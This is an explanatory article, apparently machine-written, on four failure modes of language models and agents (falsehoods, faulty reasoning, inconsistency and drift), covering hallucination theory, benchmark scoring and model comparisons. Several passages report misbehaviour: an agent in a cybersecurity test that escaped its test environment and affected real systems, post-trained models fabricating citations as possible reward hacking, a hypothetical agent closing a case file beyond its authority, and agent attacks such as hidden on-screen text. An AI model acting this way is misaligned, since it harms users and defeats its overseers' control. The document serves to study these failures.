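# Four basic failure modes of generative and agentic AI: factual errors, faulty reasoning, inconsistency and drift

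## The four failure modes and the systems that produce them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to instructions in ordinary language. Systems that produce text use a language model, a large neural network that predicts how a passage of text will continue. Agentic AI uses such a model to carry out longer tasks, with tools and some freedom to act. Both kinds of system can fail as any software does, such as when a server crashes or a connection drops. They also fail in four ways that follow from how developers train and run language models: they state falsehoods, reason badly, give different answers to the same question, and change their behaviour over time.

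Suppose a welfare office puts a benefits assistant on its website. A woman with two children asks whether her household qualifies for a monthly payment. A household of three qualifies only if it earns $3,000 a month or less, and hers earns $3,200, so the correct answer is no. The assistant can get this wrong in several different ways, and how a language model generates text explains most of them.

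### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks an end marker. This process produces the whole reply to the woman, including the figure for the income limit. If the office has included the benefit rules in the model's input, the model can copy the figure from them. Otherwise the figure comes from patterns the network learned in training.

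Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. During pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, they adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use for answering questions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a sum is correct. After post-training, the model still predicts one token at a time.

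The generative AI volume of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) traces false output to the design of generative models, which approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. The same process can produce text that is accurate and consistent or text that is wrong or contradicts itself.

The program usually picks the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, adjusts the draw by making each token's chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text ends with "the income limit is $", and the model gives 70% to 3,000, 20% to 3,500 and 10% to 2,500 (treating each figure as one token for simplicity). At T = 1 the draw follows these percentages. At T = 0.5 they become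 about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an answer more repeatable but not more accurate. If the correct limit were $3,000 but the model gave 70% to 3,500, a temperature near zero would produce the wrong limit almost every time.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) points out that chat models of 2022 typically replied at once, whereas newer reasoning models can spend minutes or hours on a problem. The chain of thought consists of tokens like any other text, so if it contains an early mistake, the model predicts everything that follows partly from that mistake.

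### From model to agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, uses tools and acts on the results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines agents in much the same way and adds that human review is limited or comes later. Acting includes sending commands to other software, making payments, sending messages, changing records and running code.

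An agent runs a model in a loop. Software around the model supplies a goal and a list of tools. The model generates text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a query to the office's income records. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the loop. If the benefits assistant were built as an agent, it might fetch the woman's declared income, fetch the current rule, compare the two figures and send her a letter. A run is one complete attempt at a question or task, whether it takes a single reply or a hundred steps.

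Schneider distinguishes generative from agentic AI slightly differently. An agentic system must show complex reasoning, including planning and reflection, and interact with an environment through tools. Schneider also counts reasoning models as part of agentic AI. The loop is a more useful dividing line for studying failures, because a reasoning model without tools can reason badly but cannot delete a user's files.

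### The four failures

A system has factual integrity when what it states is true, or when the source it was instructed to use supports it. The assistant lacks it when it puts the limit at $3,500 and tells the woman that she qualifies. Most people call such a statement a hallucination, meaning a plausible claim that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported. Truth and support from the source do not always coincide. If the office has loaded last year's leaflet, which gives a limit of $2,800, an assistant that repeats that figure matches its source but is wrong about the current limit.

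An assistant can have every fact right and still fail. It might quote the $3,000 limit and the $3,200 income correctly, then conclude that the household earns less than the limit. This is a failure of reasoning integrity, which requires the steps to support the answer and the written steps to reflect what produced it. The second requirement is needed because a model can print a comparison of two figures that had no influence on its answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems right, because an assistant that refuses the woman after mistaking her for a single person, with a lower limit, reaches the correct decision, but the same mistake will turn away a family that qualifies.

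Consistency is agreement between answers that should agree, with the date held fixed. Suppose the woman asks in the morning and gets a yes, then asks again after lunch and gets a no. This can happen even if nothing has changed in between, because with the probabilities above and a temperature of 1, about one run in five gives the limit as $3,500, which leads to a yes. Her two answers cannot both be right, so she can tell that something is wrong without knowing the limit. She would have learned much less from two matching answers, because an assistant that gets the limit wrong in every run is also consistent.

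Stability means that a system's behaviour stays the same over time, and drift is the loss of stability, either within one conversation or between dates. For example, the assistant correctly tells the woman no in June but tells her yes in July, although the limit and her income haven't changed, perhaps because the company that supplies the model has replaced it with a newer version. Within a single long conversation, the assistant may start out calculating for a household of three and forty messages later calculate for a household of two. Drift in this sense is a change in the system. If the government raises the limit on 1 July and the assistant still quotes $3,000, its behaviour is stable but its statement is false, so the failure is factual.

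### Failures that need tools or permissions

None of the four failure modes requires tools or any freedom to act. Text generation alone can produce a false figure, a step that does not follow, or two runs that disagree, and drift needs only a long conversation or a change to the system. Pan and colleagues recount two incidents in which the system did nothing but produce text. Deloitte Australia prepared a report for the government that cited nonexistent works and included a made-up court quotation, errors that an AI system had apparently produced. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the case went to a tribunal.

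Other failures cannot happen without the loop. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. The lowest, technical components, includes unsupported generation, unsound or unfaithful reasoning, and drift. The next is the operational loop, where an agent selects the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check or retries endlessly. The third, conduct, covers actions outside an agent's authority, and the highest covers networks of agents and their governance. A benefits assistant fails at the level of conduct if it closes the woman's case file because its account can edit records when it only needed to read them. If the same model could only chat with her, it could at worst have told her that her case was closed.

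A workable test is to ask whether the failure could still occur if the system had no tools. This helps to separate cases that look alike. Models sometimes call a function that does not exist, or pass invalid values to one that does. The call is itself generated text, so a model invents a function name in much the same way as it invents an income limit, but without tools there would be no call to get wrong. Real incidents also span more than one level. Pan and colleagues find all four levels in a case from cybersecurity testing, where an agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going past the boundary and affected real systems, while the people running the test had weak oversight of it.

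*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes reliability as cumulative: agentic systems inherit the problems of generative ones and add problems with goals, adaptation and coordination. Mistakes also have different consequences when an agent makes them. A chatbot with the wrong limit misinforms the woman, who may still check with the office, while an agent with the wrong limit may already have paid her money that the office will later want back.

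### How other authors divide the ground

The four names are not standard terms. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk now exist, each organised differently. Its own taxonomy has ten top-level categories, with "Reliability" and "Agentic AI" as separate entries. Some of the disagreement among taxonomies is only about wording, but some of it affects what a tester would look for.

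NIST groups most of these failures under "confabulation", one of its twelve risks of generative AI. The term covers false content presented with confidence, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and statements that contradict earlier ones in the same context. NIST also warns of confabulated logic, in which a model lays out steps towards a wrong answer. The term is too broad for anyone who has to repair the assistant, because these errors need different fixes. Supplying the current rules may correct a wrong limit, but it won't help a model that already has the rules and compares two numbers wrongly. A broad term is still defensible, since the same process of prediction produces all of these errors and they look much the same to the user, fluent and confident. NIST's definition doesn't cover contradictions between separate runs, because it is limited to a single context, and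 drift is not among the twelve risks.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), by contrast, lists fifteen failure modes in three groups, according to where in the system they arise. Hallucination and self-contradiction are separate entries in the group of reasoning failures, alongside collapsed planning and overconfidence, so "reasoning failure" in Vinay's sense includes factual errors. Loss of earlier conversation, which would count as a cause of drift on the definition above, belongs to the group for input and context, and errors in calling tools belong to the group for system and operational failures. Sorting by location helps engineers who want to know which part of the system to inspect. The abstract names "version drift" (changes between model versions) as one of the fifteen, but no entry in the body of the paper has that name.

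The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes the perspective of a tester before launch. It names five risks, starting with "hallucination and inaccuracy", which it defines to include errors about universal facts and errors about specific sources such as company policies. This definition matches both halves of factual integrity. The other risks are bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The list omits bad reasoning, although IMDA does advise testing the parts inside an application because a correct output can mask a fault, as when the system answers correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. The kit treats consistency as a quality of test results and says testers should not draw confident conclusions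 if scores fluctuate across runs. That is sound advice about testing, but for the woman with two different answers, the fluctuation is itself the fault. The kit covers change over time at the end, under monitoring and re-testing.

Microsoft's grouping has a different purpose again. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (April 2025) separates safety failures from security failures, and "novel" failures, which arise only in agents, from "existing" ones. It classes hallucination as existing, and notes that such failures become more important in agents because of their impact or likelihood. The June 2026 revision, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarises, adds seven categories, none of which is one of the four basic failures. Six describe attacks or abuses of trust, such as malicious plugins, hidden text on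 a screen that an agent is viewing, or one agent claiming false permissions from another. The seventh, disclosure of an agent's internal workings, matters mainly because it helps an attacker. Session contamination is the closest to drift, since material introduced early on biases later steps, but it involves an adversary planting that material, whereas a conversation can drift without an attack. The additions draw on twelve months of work by a red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. Such a team will mostly find attacks, so its list is not evidence that ordinary errors have become rare.

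Even authors who use the same terms divide the categories differently. Pan and colleagues treat agreement between repeated runs as part of reliable reasoning, at least for answers the system presents as certain, so they would count a yes followed by a no as a reasoning failure. Lin and Zhang list hallucination as typical of generative systems and flawed reasoning as typical of agentic ones, although a chatbot with no tools can also compare two incomes incorrectly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also uses the term integrity, which it divides into epistemic, control, temporal, organisational and ecosystem integrity. Temporal integrity covers long conversations, memory, updates and shifts in the incoming data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

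"Drift" causes the most confusion, because engineers used the word long before chatbots. Data drift means that the inputs to a system have changed, and concept drift means that the correct output for a given input has changed. Lin and Zhang place data drift in the data layer of their eleven-layer scheme and concept drift in the layer for continuous learning. When the government raises the income limit on 1 July and the assistant repeats the old one, an engineer who uses the word in this older sense will report concept drift, even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

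## How a model comes to state falsehoods

A model may repeat falsehoods from its training data, but it would produce falsehoods even if it were trained only on true text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pretrained models and offers a separate explanation of why falsehoods survive post-training. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, seven months after a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the article's four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

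### Sorting valid statements from errors

The proof compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is, roughly speaking, at least as hard as judging, because a model that reliably avoids errors must already give valid statements higher probabilities than invalid ones. Whatever makes judging difficult will therefore also cause errors in the model's output.

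Every plausible statement on a subject belongs either to a set V of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", or to a set E of errors. All the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement sampled from it at temperature 1 belongs to E.

The model can also serve as a classifier. Mix statements so that half come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. Accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of the mixture that this rule gets wrong. Theorem 1 then reads:

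err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements per error, which is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Calibration here concerns the model's internal probabilities, not any confidence it expresses in words.

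Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the correct date, which makes up half the mixture. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

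The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so the model generates it at more than twice that rate. This half of the proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

When the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability but has not yet produced a false output. But suppose that true statements below the threshold account for 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model also places 30% of its probability below the threshold. The true statements there can take up at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of that 30% goes to errors.

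An uncalibrated model can avoid errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, but its δ is large because it puts all its probability on a response that makes up only part of the training text. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so further training should reduce δ. The preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

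### Facts that appear once

The difficulty of the sorting depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to avoid "Greatings" without having seen that mistake, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws the same distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them. The error rate on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them are missing from the training data.

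A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the training data alone to estimate how often the next fact will be one that the data never contained. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were each the only one of their species in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

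Theorem 3 turns this into a lower bound on errors. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These errors need not be on the facts seen once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that remembers every fact in its training data, including those it saw once, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is still about 20%. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts the model never saw.

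Nothing in the training data depends on the answer to an unseen question, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were chosen at random after training. The classifier is therefore right on unseen questions only half the time on average, whatever the model has learned.

The exact bound subtracts three corrections from the 20%: δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The second is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The third is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the simple version of the rule holds only for large training sets.

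Country capitals appear so often in training data that almost none appears only once. The bound is therefore close to zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. The income limit for a national benefit is probably similar, since government sites, newspapers and advice pages all repeat it. A local supplement recorded in the minutes of one council meeting is more like a birthday, because it may appear only once. A benefits assistant working from memory could be reliable about the national limit but invent the local supplement, and state both in the same tone.

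Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose with that share, from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate below the share because miscalibration rose as well. They then fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. In one transformer, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The repetition also made the model overconfident about those examples, so errors fell as calibration worsened, as the theorem predicts. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition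 reduced them by 8 to 10%. The experiments support the direction of the relationship but do not establish a precise rate for a large commercial model.

Repetition in the training data does not guarantee accuracy either. Kalai and colleagues note that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's references, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store references, compared with a database. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. They report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word in its chain of thought and counted one D.

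### Why guessing survives post-training

These theorems concern pretrained models. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so something else must explain why finished products still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, then:

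Expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Expected score for abstaining = 0, so guessing is better whenever p > 0

When a test scores a wrong answer the same as a blank, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises a model's expected score. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability of being right. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the test questions, which they call open-rubric scoring.

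They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its grading guide could still score "I don't know" lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although almost anyone running a benefits office would prefer GPT-5-mini.

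The derivation shows what a test rewards, but not that tests made the models behave this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so what the tests reward shapes the models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which the people who compare answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones and the reward then reflects that preference.

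Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence of the incentive in twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine, and a third of them had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. A model that offers no citation cannot fabricate one, so the low base figure does not mean that the base models knew the literature better. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

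This fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was strongest, and it did not. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, including instructions to supply references they do not have. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models under different rewards, which this study did not do.

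### Falsehoods from other sources

The theorems assume error-free training text, but real collections contain mistakes, myths and conspiracy theories, and base models reproduce some of them. If many websites misstate the income limit, a model can learn the wrong figure and give it with high probability. The preprint notes that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions. Post-training is less likely to help with an obscure error that no reviewer notices.

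Facts also go out of date, for example when the government raises the limit, but in the theorem, each statement is permanently valid or invalid.

A model can also contradict a document in its prompt. The preprint calls errors that conflict with the user's prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and those that conflict with the training data or the outside world extrinsic hallucinations. The general theorem extends to prompts, but the argument about facts seen once mostly doesn't apply here, because the prompt contains the answer. If the office supplies a page with separate limits for households of two, three and four people, the assistant may copy the figure from the wrong row or give a more familiar figure from its training. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, therefore reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Naboulsi cites earlier research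 that found error rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer. Some of those errors may occur because the search returns the wrong case.

Unusual questions can also lead a model to state falsehoods. The preprint's example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model whose training text mostly compares the materials themselves may answer "lead".

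### True statements and supported statements

A statement is grounded if the documents supplied to the model support it, whether or not it is true. A statement that contradicts a supplied document is not grounded.

The assistant that repeated last year's leaflet was grounded but wrong. An answer can also be correct without being grounded. Suppose the office supplies only a guide to filling in the form, which doesn't mention a limit, and the assistant adds that the limit is $3,000. The woman gets the right figure, but it came from training and nothing in the guide supports it. The assistant will fill gaps from memory in the same way when its memory is wrong. Replacing the leaflet fixes the first problem. To fix the second, the office has to supply the rule or get the assistant to stop when its documents don't cover a question.

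Theorists do not always distinguish false statements from statements absent from the source of the training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala defines truth only by that source. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact and everything else as a hallucination, even where Wikipedia is wrong or omits a true statement. The later theorems avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is true.

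### Whether hallucination is inherent

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. In the preprint, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Theorem 1 implies that such a program must be badly calibrated, but a finished product doesn't need to match the statistics of its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain from answering them.

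*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects this account. It argues that a transformer only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when its output is no longer factual. On this view, a model does not choose between answering and abstaining, and "I don't know" is one more learned pattern. As evidence, the paper reports that an external checker, the "Licensing Oracle", prevented all false answers in its tests. The checker compares each proposed answer with a structured store of facts and blocks any answer the store does not support.

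That result shows that a checker works where someone has already written the facts down, but it doesn't rule out other methods. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, so training can change when a model abstains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The lower bound for pretrained models applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, not only to transformers.

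The same paper describes a broader impossibility result by Xu and colleagues from 2024. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. The proof rules out a model that is always right, but not one that sometimes declines to answer, because their definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever the question has an answer.

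In a 2026 theoretical analysis, Das and Srivastava find that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination. In their analysis, the hallucination rate depends on "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If it gives them 10%, nearly all of that 10% will usually fall on false statements, because true ones are rare among plausible statements. More training data alone does not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. This result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly state that $3,200 is more than $3,000 without having seen that sentence. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination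 even if the model keeps producing new ones.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a setting in which rules can be learned. An algorithm receives an endless series of correct strings from an unknown formal language and must produce new ones. Earlier work had shown that if the list of candidate languages is countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues show that for any error rate above zero, there is an uncountable collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. This strict hierarchy makes the permitted error rate a meaningful measure of difficulty. The result has little bearing on commercial systems, however, because any collection of languages that finite computer programs can define is countable, and even there the finite number of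 mistakes may be very large.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, raise a more serious difficulty for the claim that models can simply abstain. They assume that the training data is perfect and includes every fact, and that the model is free to reject any statement. The only constraint is that the model must store a set of arbitrary facts in a limited number of bits and then give each statement a confidence score. They prove that under the usual training loss, the best use of this memory is to give every fact the same high score and to give that score to some false statements too. No confidence threshold can therefore remove these false statements without removing the facts as well. The fraction of false statements that receive the high score is 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits per fact, so with ten bits it is about one in a thousand. Because plausible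 falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, even a small fraction is a great many statements.

Their experiments agree fairly well with this. Small transformers that learned 15,145 random strings gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. A pretrained model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers, used memory within 14 to 22% of the theoretical optimum. These models scored strings rather than writing answers, so the figures do not translate into chatbot error rates.

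The database in the preprint's example avoids falsehoods because it can store every answer it gives. A language model has to fit arbitrary facts into whatever capacity is left after learning grammar, reasoning and everything else that lowers the training loss more. Deciding when to abstain also uses some of that capacity. At a given capacity, better grading can make a model reject more falsehoods, but it will then also reject more truths. Incentives still matter in this account. Guo and Li found that training with more weight on recalling facts led to more hallucination, and they advise putting more weight on rejecting falsehoods. Their theory also explains why retrieval helps. If a benefits office supplies the current rules, the network only has to read the limit correctly instead of remembering it.

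## Measuring factual errors

To measure how often a system states falsehoods, a tester has to choose the questions and decide what counts as a wrong answer and how to treat a refusal. These choices can reverse the ranking of two models. Most tests use short questions without sources, answers checked against documents, long answers split into single claims, or conversations of several turns.

### Short questions without sources

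In the simplest design, the model gets a question with one short answer and has no documents or search tool, so it must rely on what it learned in training. SimpleQA, the test used in the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, works this way. One of its questions asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests professional knowledge. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. It had many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. The prompt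 tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second language model, the model judge, compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. The judge grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, the judge grades the reply as not attempted.

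Grading can fail because the reference answer is wrong or the question is still ambiguous. Artificial Analysis fixed questions of both kinds when it revised the set in October 2026. The judge can also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that model judges misgrade even mathematical answers and sometimes accept long, wrong responses, which rewards a model for padding a guess. Jackson and colleagues chose their judge from several candidates because its grades agreed best with human grades.

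Changing the judge can by itself change scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved a group of checks to a single newer judge, most models' scores on its Intelligence Index shifted by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. The index averages many tests, so the shift on a single test may have been larger.

Hedged answers are also hard to classify, because a reply like "I would guess $3,000" is neither a confident claim nor a refusal. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is a deliberate simplification.

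The resulting rates also do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough, so a model that scores poorly may still correctly answer nearly everything people ask it.

### Turning grades into a score

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions, and the judge gives no partial grades.

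| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 500 |
| Wrong | 400 | 150 |
| Abstained | 50 | 350 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 55% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 42% | 23% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 89% | 30% |
| Right minus wrong, in percentage points | 15 | 35 |
| Mean score per question, penalty of 3 per error | −0.65 | 0.05 |

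Model A does better on accuracy but worse on every other measure. Any of the three "wrong" percentages could reasonably be called a hallucination rate, although for model A they range from 40% to 89%. The percentage of attempted questions that were answered wrongly should matter to a person who has just received an answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers as a percentage of all questions not answered correctly show how often the model answers when it doesn't know.

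That last measure can get worse when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 300 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 800 right answers, 150 wrong answers and 50 abstentions. It would be more useful and no more misleading, but its rate would rise from 30% to 75%, because the same 150 errors would be a share of 200 questions instead of 500. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, the best possible.

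Deducting L points for each error makes the trade-off explicit. Model A's mean score is then 0.55 − 0.40L and model B's is 0.50 − 0.15L. The two are equal at L = 0.2, so model B is better whenever an error does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. This is surely true for a welfare office.

### Current scores, and a misleading 4.2%

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and two other figures. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then:

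Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

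The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting ranks first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12% of the total and more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

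Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 at its high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50%. Carbon was wrong on about 5% of all questions. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 13 points when a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, but by the rounded figures the two would tie if a wrong answer subtracted about three times as much as a right answer adds.

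Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon hallucinated at 4.2% on factual questions. This is the share of false answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. The figure matches the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon's medium setting, not the 11% for its high setting. According to Voss, it was the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. Carbon therefore failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, so its false answers made up at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%), or some 70 out of 3,000.

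So false answers were rarer than the headline suggests, although the model may have left up to half the questions without a full answer. With so few errors, a small number of grading mistakes can noticeably change the rate. If the judge misgraded 20 partially correct answers as wrong, the rate would rise by more than a percentage point.

Others have made the same mistake with the denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures add up to 142%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

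A model can have a low rate without knowing much, so the rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. By the formula, it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right.

Published questions can also leak into training data, which would raise scores without making a model more reliable elsewhere. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private and compares results on the public and private sets. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no sign of leakage.

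### Stating the penalty in the question

A model cannot judge how cautious to be if the tester applies a penalty only afterwards, so Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tested whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a safeguard against hallucination.

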